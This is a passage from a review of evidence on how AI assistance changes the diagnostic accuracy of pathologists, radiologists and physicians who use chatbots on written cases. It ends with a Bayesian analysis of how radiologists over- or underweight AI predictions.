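| Benign or malignant, from tissue frozen during surgery | 99 | 76.8% | 88.0% | 11.2 |
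| Where a metastatic tumor started | 160 | 78.4% | 90.1% | 11.7 |
| Lung cancer or a metastasis from elsewhere, from a biopsy | 129 | 79.7% | 89.3% | 9.6 |
| Type of lung cancer | 270 | 90.1% | 95.1% | 5.0 |
| **All tasks** | **658** | **83.2%** | **91.7%** | **8.5** |

All eight pathologists improved. The effect was about as large when the researchers analyzed only the first session, before anyone had seen a case twice, so memory of the cases is unlikely to explain the improvement.

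The trial produced 5,264 pairs of readings. The pathologist was wrong without AI and right with it in 477 pairs (9.1%), and the reverse happened in 32 (0.6%). In only 12 of those 32 did the pathologist adopt an incorrect answer from the AI. The other 20 may largely reflect the ordinary inconsistency of reading the same slide twice.

Harm was rare mainly because the AI gave an incorrect answer in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake, although in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. The AI alone was 97.7% accurate, which was higher than the accuracy of the pathologists who used it.

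The cases may have suited the model unusually well. In earlier tests, its AUC was 1.000 for telling lung cancers from metastases in biopsies, and at least 0.999 on frozen sections that pathologists had been unsure about. When Guo and colleagues later ran it on consecutive patients at the same hospital, its AUC for frozen sections was 0.970. If a hospital's AI makes more mistakes than the one in the trial, and its pathologists are no better at spotting them, the AI will more often lead them to a wrong diagnosis.

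### What makes the gain larger or smaller

Even with the same readers and the same AI, the benefit can vary from one finding to another. In a 2021 study, now mainly of historical interest, Seah and colleagues tested radiologists with and without a deep-learning model that covered 127 findings on chest X-rays. Damar and Yaman (2026) report in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* that the radiologists' average AUC, counting each finding equally, rose from 0.713 without the model to 0.808 with it. Their accuracy improved significantly for 102 findings, but not for the other 25.

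One reason for such differences is that readers who already do well have less to gain. Across Qin's 26 fracture studies, the average gain was 12.5 points in the 13 with the lowest unassisted sensitivity and 6.4 points in the other 13. But assistance removed a similar share of missed fractures in both groups, 37% in the first and 40% in the second.

However, AI doesn't always produce a large gain where doctors perform poorly without it, because cases that are hard for doctors may be hard for AI too. In the lung cancer studies pooled by Zhao and colleagues, sensitivity rose only from 55% to 62% on chest X-rays, but from 78% to 89% on CT. If a rib hides a tumor on an X-ray, the software may have little to detect.

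AI can help more when a task is hard for the doctors reading the images but not for the software. Zhao's review includes a 2022 study by Nakagawa and colleagues in which two general radiologists judged from CT whether tumors of the nose and sinuses had invaded the eye socket. Head and neck specialists normally make this judgment. With help from a neural network based on the VGG-16 design, the radiologists' specificity rose from 48% to 96%.

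An AI can help doctors read images more accurately even when it is less accurate than they are. Pauling and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested Milvue's SmartUrgences software on 107 X-ray examinations of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disorder that makes bones brittle. The AI alone was right in 74.8% of examinations, and the seven radiologists alone were right in 83.4% on average. With the AI's help, the radiologists averaged 90.7%, which was better than either alone.

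Most of that improvement came from fewer false alarms, even though the AI raised many. Among the 42 examinations without a fracture, the AI raised 18 false alarms. The average radiologist raised 9.9 without AI and 4.7 with it. The radiologists must have dismissed most of the AI's false alarms and withdrawn many of their own.

Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect with BoneView, Gleamer's fracture detector, in *A Prospective Approach to Integration of AI Fracture Detection Software in Radiographs*. The AI alone was slightly more sensitive than the two residents were without it (86.9% against 84.7%), but much less specific (84.7% against 97.1%). With its help, the residents' sensitivity rose to 91.3% and their specificity stayed about the same.

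### When the AI finds what the doctor misses

Both results depend on the AI and the readers making different mistakes, since neither can correct an error they share.

Damar and Yaman measured this overlap in 920 emergency patients in Türkiye who had a chest X-ray and then a CT scan within four hours. A commercial system, hChestXR version 1, and an emergency physician with ten years' experience independently checked each X-ray for eight types of finding. The CT reports served as the reference standard and confirmed 1,232 findings. The table shows what the system and the physician detected, overall and for four of the eight types.

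| Finding | Confirmed on CT | Both detected | AI only | Physician only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 65 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| Nodule or mass | 98 | 18.4% | 44.9% | 14.3% | 22.4% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 153 | 30.7% | 27.5% | 24.8% | 17.0% |
| Lung opacity (a hazy or white area) | 249 | 56.6% | 19.3% | 19.7% | 4.4% |
| **All eight findings** | **1,232** | **45.0%** | **28.0%** | **17.0%** | **10.0%** |

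The AI and the physician were equally sensitive for lung opacity, at about 76%, but the AI could still help because the two missed some different opacities. The AI detected 48 that the physician had missed, and the physician detected 49 that the AI had missed.

Damar and Yaman then calculated what would happen if a finding counted as present whenever either the physician or the AI reported it. Sensitivity would rise to 90.0%, from 62.0% for the physician and 73.0% for the AI. Specificity would fall to 90.0%, from 92.5% for the physician and 97.0% for the AI, because this rule keeps every false alarm from either one. If a finding counted only when both reported it, specificity would be 99.5%, but sensitivity would be 45.0%.

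Whether the "either" rule is worthwhile depends on what it replaces. It adds 345 correct findings and 153 false alarms compared with the physician alone, and 210 correct findings and 434 false alarms compared with the AI alone. How much the false alarms matter depends on the finding, since a missed pneumothorax can be far more dangerous than an unnecessary second look.

These combined results were calculated without the physician ever seeing the AI's output. A doctor who saw it could dismiss some false alarms, which would keep specificity higher than under the "either" rule, but might also dismiss some correct findings. The results show how much this AI could help this physician, who also worked without the patients' histories. Some findings that neither detected may have been invisible on an X-ray, because CT shows much smaller abnormalities.

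### Risk of bias and funding

Zhao and colleagues had some concern about bias in 13 of their 34 studies and high concern in another four. The main problem was that readers often used AI in the second session, when they had already seen the cases once. Leaving out seven studies with no washout period or an unclear reading order made little difference (sensitivity still rose by 13 points), though a washout period doesn't remove the effect of practice.

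Qin and colleagues rated eight of their 26 studies at high risk of bias, six of them because of how the researchers chose the cases. They suggest that some studies included too many easy fractures, which would leave less room for AI to help and make its benefit look too small. They also warn that some studies lost readers, which would make the benefit look too large if those who stayed were more enthusiastic about AI. Only one of the 26 used the crossover design they consider best, in which readers use AI for half the cases in each session.

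Qin and colleagues had no outside funding for their review and declared no competing interests, but some of the studies they pooled have commercial links. Ten of the 26 studies tested BoneView. One of these was a 2021 study by Duron and colleagues, who, according to the review, developed BoneView at Gleamer.

Academic teams can also have a stake in the result, because many of them test models they built themselves. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, sensitivity rose by 14 points with custom-built models and by 10 points with BoneView. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but a team's own model may also do unusually well on images that resemble its training data.

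Commercial funding was less common in the skin cancer studies. Krakowski and colleagues recorded private-sector funding for two of their 12 studies, one of them only partly funded that way. A bigger weakness is that eight of the 12 took place in experimental settings rather than clinics.

In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) found 11 studies that had followed patients in clinics, but only one gave usable sensitivity and specificity figures for dermatologists working with AI. In that study (Winkler and colleagues, 2023), 22 dermatologists used a FotoFinder system on 228 skin lesions. With AI, their sensitivity was 100% and their specificity 83.7%, according to *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*. Only 38 of the lesions were melanomas, so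 the result is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 91%.

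## Average gains when doctors consult a chatbot on written cases

Two doctors who consult a chatbot about the same patient may ask different questions and get different answers, whereas in a study of image-reading AI, every doctor sees the same output for the same scan. In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 US physicians who had used GPT-4 on written cases and found four ways of asking. Copy-pasters gave the chatbot the entire case, while selective copy-pasters gave it only the sections they thought relevant. Summarizers described the case in their own words. Searchers typed short queries, often because they already had an answer in mind and needed one more fact.

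The chatbot replies in free text, and the doctor has to work out which parts matter. A chatbot study therefore tests how well doctors question the chatbot and interpret its replies, as well as the chatbot's medical knowledge.

The cases are usually *vignettes*, written summaries of a patient's history, examination and test results. Someone has already interviewed the patient and picked out the facts worth recording. Doctors in a clinic have to do this themselves, so an AI's score on vignettes is a poor guide to how it would do without a doctor to collect the information.

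### How researchers score diagnostic reasoning

The simplest score is the share of cases in which the doctor's first diagnosis is right, or in which the right diagnosis is on a short list of candidates, called a *differential diagnosis*. Even this score depends a lot on how strict the marking is. Rao and colleagues tested 21 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, for *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026). When only a fully correct answer counted, every model failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*. On a combined measure of five reasoning tasks, the same models averaged between 0.64 and 0.78.

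In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) scored doctors' reasoning as well as their answers. The doctors filled in a grid for each case, and physicians who didn't know which doctors had used AI marked it.

| Part of the answer | Most points available |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 6 |
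| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps, such as further tests | 2 |
| **Total** | **19** |

(The written description could also mean 2 points for each of three next steps, but the published medians all match whole or half points out of 19.)

A doctor who lists three plausible diagnoses, gives complete evidence for and against each, and orders the right tests can score 17 out of 19 (89%) despite choosing the wrong final diagnosis. A doctor who names only the right diagnosis, explains it fully, and orders the right tests scores 9 out of 19 (47%).

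The rubric rewards doctors for considering alternative diagnoses, a habit that may protect later patients even if it doesn't help the current one. It also rewards completeness, since an empty box earns no points. Chatbots readily fill every box, so they may outscore doctors by more on this rubric than they would if only correct diagnoses counted.

Two physicians marked each case independently and discussed any scores that differed by more than 10%. Agreement among the three main graders was substantial, with a weighted kappa of 0.66.

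### A trial that found no clear benefit

Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023 with 50 US physicians, of whom 26 had finished their training and 24 were residents. They randomly assigned half to use GPT-4, through ChatGPT Plus, alongside conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only the conventional resources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. The vignettes had never been public, so they can't have been in GPT-4's training data.

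The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Doctors with GPT-4 were about 80 seconds faster per case, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The benefit could be larger for final diagnoses. The odds that a final diagnosis was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 as without it, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0.

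The researchers also gave the six cases to GPT-4 alone, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. The confidence interval for that difference was wide, from 2 to 30 points, because GPT-4 gave only 18 answers to six cases.

GPT-4 had two advantages when the researchers tested it without doctors. They had refined its prompt in advance, and they always gave it the whole case. Siden and colleagues examined the chat logs for 95 of the trial's cases to test whether getting the whole case mattered. They had expected physicians who gave GPT-4 more of the case to score higher, but none of the four ways physicians queried it was associated with higher scores.

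This makes it less likely that GPT-4's advantage came simply from seeing the whole case. The evidence isn't conclusive, because physicians chose how to ask, and those who pasted in the whole case may have been the ones who found it hardest. Siden and colleagues also couldn't reliably classify the instructions physicians gave with the case, so better prompting could still explain part of the gap. Physicians may also have seen good suggestions and not used them, which the trial did not measure.

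A companion trial with the same model had a more positive result. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested 92 physicians on management decisions, such as which treatment to give. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), but they took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026). The two trials' confidence intervals overlap, so GPT-4 may not have helped more with management than with diagnosis.

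### A much larger gain in Pakistan

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (*Nature Health*, 2026) describes a similar trial, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran between December 2024 and May 2025. They randomized 60 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had first taken a course on using language models, and 58 completed the study. Half could use GPT-4o alongside conventional resources, and the others had only conventional resources. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes.

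Doctors scored an average of 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than doctors who used it.

The scoring method is unlikely to explain why the gain was so much larger in Pakistan than in the US. In the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, Akhtar (2025) described a rubric with the same parts as the one Goh and colleagues used. Doctors with AI had fairly similar scores in the two trials, with a median of 76% in the US and a mean of 71.4% in Pakistan. The scores of doctors without AI were far apart, at 74% in the US and 42.6% in Pakistan.

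Harder cases or stricter marking in Pakistan could account for some of the 31-point gap between the two groups of unassisted doctors. GPT-4o alone scored about 83% in Pakistan, while the older GPT-4 scored 92% in the US. If the cases and marking had been equally demanding, one would expect the newer model to score higher. But the two models' scores differ by only 9 points, so case difficulty could explain the whole gap between the doctors only if the Pakistani cases were much harder for doctors without being much harder for AI.

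A lower starting point is a more plausible explanation, and a trial in three countries supports it. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* randomized 249 physicians to work on vignettes with or without GPT-4o. Access improved performance by 18% in Kenya, 10.7% in Indonesia and 7.2% in the Netherlands, and it narrowed the gap between the Kenyan and Dutch doctors. The Dutch gain is close to the largest that Goh and colleagues could not rule out, although the two trials scored different things.

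However, the Pakistani doctors also seem to have made better use of the chatbot's help than the American doctors did. GPT-4o alone scored about 39 points higher than the unassisted Pakistani doctors, and doctors who used it gained 27.5 points, or 71% of that gap. The American doctors gained 2 points of a 16-point gap, or 13%. If they had also closed 71% of the gap, they would have gained about 11 points, which is outside the trial's confidence interval. The comparison is rough because the 16-point gap is very uncertain.

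Training might be the reason. According to LUMS, the doctors received 20 hours of it, including how to recognize when the AI is wrong. But the trial can't show what the training added, because both groups received it. To measure that, researchers would need to randomize the training as well as access to GPT-4o. Doctors who find a case difficult also have good reason to accept more of an AI's suggestions, so the higher uptake could be a result of the lower starting point.

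The American trial offers only weak evidence that experience with chatbots helps. Physicians who used them more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while the others scored half a point lower. The confidence interval for the first group runs from −7 to 16, so experience may have made no difference.

LUMS also reports that physicians did better than GPT-4o alone in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Doctors who combined their own strengths with GPT-4o's could therefore have outscored GPT-4o alone, but on average the assisted doctors did not.

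### Combining the results of many studies

Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies published between January 2020 and June 2025, with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. They found that language models improved physicians' accuracy by a standardized mean difference (Hedges' *g*) of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29).

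Hedges' *g* puts results from different scales on a common one by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores:

*g* = *J* × (assisted mean − unassisted mean) / pooled standard deviation

*J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small studies' tendency to exaggerate this ratio. A *g* of 0.20 means the average assisted score is a fifth of a standard deviation above the average unassisted score. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of unassisted scores fall below the assisted average, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

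Researchers usually call an effect of this size small. Goh and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 16.2 points when they planned their trial, so an effect of 0.20 would be about 3 points on their rubric. That is well within their interval of −4 to 8, so their null result doesn't conflict with the positive pooled result. For a yes-or-no outcome, a standard conversion gives a rise from 50% correct to about 59%.

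The narrow interval describes only the average effect. Tretow and colleagues found that the benefit varied substantially between studies, which covered both general medicine and radiology and tested both GPT-4 and specialized systems such as AMIE and MedFound-DX-PA. A hospital therefore can't assume that a particular chatbot will give its own doctors a gain of 0.20. The 43 effect sizes also came from only 15 studies, so many of them must share doctors or cases and are not independent.

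Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reached a more cautious conclusion from studies published up to the same month. They included ten peer-reviewed studies and used three preprints only to check the results. They pooled each kind of outcome separately, which left very few studies for each.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of adding AI | 95% confidence interval |
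|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as high | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined diagnosis and management score | 2 | +4.88 points | +0.65 to +9.12 |
| Time taken | 3 | +0.4 minutes | −4.18 to +4.97 |

The gain in the combined score is statistically significant, but its *prediction interval*, which estimates the range of effects a new study might find, runs from −31.65 to 41.42 points. This is too wide to be useful, because two studies provide almost no information about how much the effect varies between settings.

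Wang and colleagues also found that clinical documents written with AI were of higher quality but had a factual error rate of roughly 26% to 36%. This rate measures errors in documents rather than wrong diagnoses, although an error in a patient's record could mislead the next doctor who reads it.

Some of the studies also tested AI alone, and in these, clinicians using AI did not always do better than the AI alone. The *g* of 0.20 does not reflect this because it only compares doctors with and without AI.

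### Trials with reasoning models

Both reviews stopped in mid-2025, before trials of doctors using the newer *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested an early one, OpenAI's o1-preview. At triage in 76 emergency department cases, it identified the correct diagnosis or something close to it 67.1% of the time, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians, according to epocrates. On written cases about managing patients' care, it scored 89%, while physicians who used GPT-4 scored 41%. The model worked alone in both comparisons, so the results don't show how much it would have helped physicians.

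Two studies gave doctors a reasoning model. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) randomized 97 clinicians, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose complex kidney cases with or without GPT-5. Huang, Ling and colleagues built PULSE, which combines a reasoning model with searches of the medical literature, and tested it in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026). Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult hormone and metabolic cases, then reconsidered their diagnoses after seeing PULSE's answers.

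| Study | AI | What counts | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | Right diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | PULSE | Right diagnosis listed first | 34.6% | 47.6% to 56.1% | 57.3% |

The 20-point gain in the nephrology trial is far larger than the gain in the American trial of GPT-4. The newer model may be one reason, but differences in trial design may also have contributed. The nephrology researchers showed clinicians a suggestion prepared in advance, so the clinicians didn't have to question GPT-5 themselves. The comparison group also had no other resources, whereas the American physicians could use Google and UpToDate. About 40% of the nephrology participants had never used a language model, so doctors can evidently gain a good deal from ready-made suggestions without much experience of chatbots.

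Clinicians in the GPT-5 group answered before seeing the suggestion, and only 25.4% of these first answers included the right diagnosis, compared with 37.2% of answers in the comparison group. This difference could be due to chance, or clinicians may have put less effort into their first answers, a risk the FDA warns of in sequential reading. Either way, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% within the GPT-5 group probably overstates the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the groups is the safer estimate.

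Huang and colleagues had no comparison group that reconsidered the cases without AI, so some of the improvement may come from reconsidering the cases. They also used another language model, GPT-5.1, to judge whether each diagnosis matched the reference standard.

All five specialists finished slightly below PULSE's own score. Six other doctors, who saw its output from the start, scored between 45.1% and 62.2%. The best of them got 51 of 82 cases right, compared with 47 for PULSE alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

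The gap between assisted doctors and AI alone was wider in the nephrology trial, mainly because clinicians often kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one. GPT-5 suggested the correct diagnosis in 178 cases where the clinician's first answer was wrong, and the clinician corrected the error in 85 of them. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, but GPT-5 may have been right in many of those 69 cases too, so this doesn't show that clinicians are good at resisting bad advice.

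## How clinicians weigh an AI prediction against their own judgement

The clinicians in the nephrology trial who kept a wrong diagnosis after seeing the right one may have given GPT-5 too little weight. How far a doctor should move towards an AI's answer depends on how reliable the AI is and on how much of its evidence the doctor has already used. Even a very accurate AI may add little if its answer is based on the same X-ray the radiologist has already read.

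In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how radiologists deal with both questions. They released their results as a working paper in 2023 and revised it in August 2026.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. Most worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group. About 60% of the radiologists had used AI tools before.

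The AI was CheXpert, an academic image classifier from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of several conditions. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity in the lungs, and any abnormality of the heart or the middle of the chest.

Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each finding, the radiologist set a slider to the probability that it was present, then decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The slider showed how far the AI shifted a radiologist's estimate, whereas a yes-or-no answer would have shown only whether it changed the radiologist's mind.

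| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients four times each, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients twice each, first without AI and then with it |

In the first design, no radiologist read the same patient both with and without AI, so memory of a case couldn't affect the results, but neither could a radiologist's two readings of the same patient be compared. The other two designs allowed that comparison. The second depends on radiologists forgetting the AI's earlier answers. They seem to have forgotten them, because they moved towards the AI when its output was on the screen but not when they had seen it in a previous session. The third can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of a second look. All three designs gave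 similar results.

Before they started, the radiologists saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and figures on its accuracy. They also had to pass a short test on how it worked. Only 16% of those who answered a survey at the end thought the AI was inaccurate, so general distrust is unlikely to explain how they used it.

Five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, provided the reference standard. They had both the X-ray and the clinical history. A finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%.

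### Closer to the AI, but no more accurate

The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best statistical combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's own would reach 0.88, so the AI's output could have helped the radiologists.

Showing the radiologists the AI's probabilities narrowed the gap between their own probabilities and the AI's by 18.3% on average, but did not bring them closer to the panel. Agarwal and colleagues measured the distance between each radiologist's probability and the panel's judgement, so a radiologist who gave 30% for a finding that the panel judged absent would be 0.30 away. The average distance was 0.226 with only the X-ray. Adding the AI increased it by 0.003, which is well within chance. Adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.009, a small but statistically significant improvement.

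The AI had almost no effect on average because it helped in some cases and did harm in others. When it gave a probability below 20%, seeing that prediction moved radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's verdict. When it gave an intermediate probability, their assessments moved further away and they made more wrong decisions about follow-up. The AI also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure without it, but worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent. 48% of the radiologists did better with AI, and a reanalysis by Yu and colleagues found that neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit.

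A different measure gives a slightly more favorable average. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalyzed data from the same 227 radiologists, using all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability. An answer counted as correct if the radiologist's and the panel's probabilities were on the same side of 50%. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Both percentages look high because many of the 15 findings are rare.

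The choice of reference standard matters more. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the Mount Sinai panel with the combined readings of the other radiologists in the experiment, the AI outperformed only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, instead of 78%. Across the standards they tried, the AI's average effect on radiologists without the history ranged from a slight benefit (0.006 closer) to a small harm (0.019 further away).

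It isn't clear which standard is best. Radiologists in the experiment may share habits and mistakes, which would inflate their scores when they are judged against one another. But the Mount Sinai panel had only five members, and on about 30% of the judgments their average was statistically indistinguishable from 50%. Confident negative predictions helped radiologists and middling ones harmed their performance, and this pattern was much the same whichever standard the researchers used. The pattern is therefore better established than the claim that the AI outperformed most radiologists.

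### How far a reader should move

Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine an existing opinion with new evidence, and it is simplest to apply with odds. A radiologist who thinks there is a 30% chance of disease has odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The *likelihood ratio* of new evidence is how many times more common that evidence is in people with the disease than in people without it. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. If an AI score has a likelihood ratio of six, the radiologist's odds should rise from 0.43 to 2.57, which is a probability of 72%.

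That calculation is correct only if the AI's score is independent of the evidence behind the radiologist's 30%, both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. Otherwise, the radiologist needs a different ratio, which compares how common the score is in patients with and without the disease who look the same to the radiologist.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Agarwal and colleagues then gave each part a weight, an approach that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

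log posterior odds = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI signal) + *d* × (reader's own log odds)

The posterior odds are the reader's odds after seeing the AI's output. A reader who follows Bayes' rule has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1, and uses the likelihood ratio that allows for overlap. A reader who ignores the AI has *b* = 0. If *d* is below 1, seeing any AI output makes the reader's own opinion less extreme.

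Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from 11,420 pairs of readings in the second and third designs. The left-hand side of the equation was the radiologist's probability with AI, and the last term was the same radiologist's probability without it. They used a machine-learning model to estimate the likelihood ratios from how often the panel judged a finding present. They also used other radiologists' readings of the same cases to keep ordinary inconsistency between readings from distorting the weights.

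They fitted three versions of the equation, which differ in what the AI's likelihood ratio takes into account. The last column measures how badly each version fits the data.

| What the likelihood ratio takes into account | *b* | *d* | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's probability for this finding | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Also the reader's own probability for this finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
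| Also the reader's and the AI's probabilities for other findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The first version fits far better than the others. It describes radiologists who treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, even though both are based on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this *signal dependence neglect*.

In this version, radiologists also moved much less than the AI's likelihood ratio would justify if its prediction really were independent of theirs. With *b* = 0.26, a likelihood ratio of 6 multiplies the odds by only 1.6. The radiologists kept most of their own opinion, since *d* = 0.88 turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 7 to 1.

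Agarwal and colleagues call it "automation neglect" when *b* is smaller than *d*, and "automation bias" when *b* is larger. Automation bias usually means making a mistake by following the AI. A radiologist who shows automation neglect in Agarwal and colleagues' sense, by giving the AI little weight overall, can still do this.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In an invented example, a radiologist sees a hazy patch on an X-ray, and the AI gives the image a middling score. The table shows how often this happens among 1,000 patients.

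| Group | With the disease | Without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | 40 | 960 |
| Those with a middling AI score | 12 (30%) | 48 (5%) |
| The 100 patients with a hazy patch | 30 | 70 |
| Those with a patch and a middling AI score | 12 (40%) | 35 (50%) |

The radiologist sees the patch and correctly estimates a 30% chance of disease. Among all 1,000 patients, a middling score is six times as common in those with the disease as in those without it (30% against 5%), so its likelihood ratio alone is 6. But the ratio is that high mostly because the score reflects the patch, which the radiologist has already taken into account. Among patients with a patch, a middling score is slightly less common in those with the disease (40% against 50%), a ratio of 0.8. Most patients whose patch is a sign of disease get a higher score, so a middling score is weak evidence that the patch is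 harmless.

The correct probability is 12 out of 47, or about 26%. A radiologist with the estimated weights uses the ratio of 6 and ends up at 43%:

0.26 × log(6) + 0.88 × log(0.43) = 0.47 − 0.75 = −0.28, which is a probability of 43%

The AI's output should have slightly lowered the radiologist's estimate of the probability that the finding was present, but the radiologist raised it from 30% to 43%. This could change the patient's care. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from radiologists' decisions that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability is above one in three. The radiologist in the example would not have recommended follow-up at 30% but does at 43%, although the correct probability is below that threshold.

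The same thing seems to have happened in the experiment. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than they had without it. The researchers calculated that a reader who used the AI correctly would have given lower ones.

### Why underweighting alone does no harm

Suppose the radiologist in the example knew about the overlap and used the correct ratio of 0.8, but gave the AI only a quarter of the weight it deserved. With *d* = 1, the estimate would fall from 30% to 29% instead of 26%. Most of the AI's information would go unused, but the estimate would still be more accurate than before.

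Agarwal and colleagues prove in general that an AI prediction can't make decisions worse on average for a reader who underweights it. Such a reader adjusts their judgement in the correct direction, but by too little. If this small adjustment is enough to make them recommend follow-up, the full adjustment would have been too. A perfect reasoner would therefore also have changed every decision that the AI changes, even though the AI will sometimes be wrong about a particular patient.

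The proof requires *d*, the weight readers give their own estimate, to be exactly 1, but its estimated value was 0.88. A reader with that weight can go wrong even when the AI's output contains no information. For example, an estimate of 32% would become 34%, just enough to cross a threshold of one in three. This effect is small compared with the error in the earlier example, which came mostly from using the wrong likelihood ratio.

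A clinician who gives the AI too much weight can do worse with it than without it, because they may cross a decision threshold when the evidence justifies only part of the move. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own can have the same effect, and can also move their judgement in the wrong direction. Giving the AI less weight limits this harm but doesn't remove it, because a smaller move in the wrong direction is still a mistake.

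Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how the AI's likelihood ratio changed when they allowed for overlap, to check whether these mistakes matched the actual results. A negative number in the table means that AI brought radiologists closer to the panel's verdict.

| Effect of ignoring overlap | Share of readings | Observed effect of AI | Effect if readers had used AI correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
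| Right direction, AI evidence not overstated | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, AI evidence overstated | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The AI helped in the first group and did harm in the other two, and the three effects roughly cancel out. A model in which radiologists' only error is to underweight the AI predicts an improvement in every group, so it can't explain the harm.

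Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of being sued might make radiologists willing to raise a probability after seeing the AI's prediction but unwilling to lower it. This explanation doesn't fit the results either, because radiologists did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

### How far to trust the estimates

The evidence that radiologists neglect overlap is stronger than the evidence for the exact weights. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis after correcting the radiologists' unassisted probabilities for over- or underconfidence. The model with neglected overlap still fitted best, but the weight on the AI (*b*) rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologists' own opinion (*d*) fell to 0.64, making the two nearly equal. The researchers had also not preregistered the comparison of models.

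The equation itself may be wrong in some situations. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 US residents to judge whether people in photographs were over 21. Participants estimated the probability, saw an AI's recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and then estimated it again. On average, they changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a view they held strongly, and hardly at all when it confirmed one.

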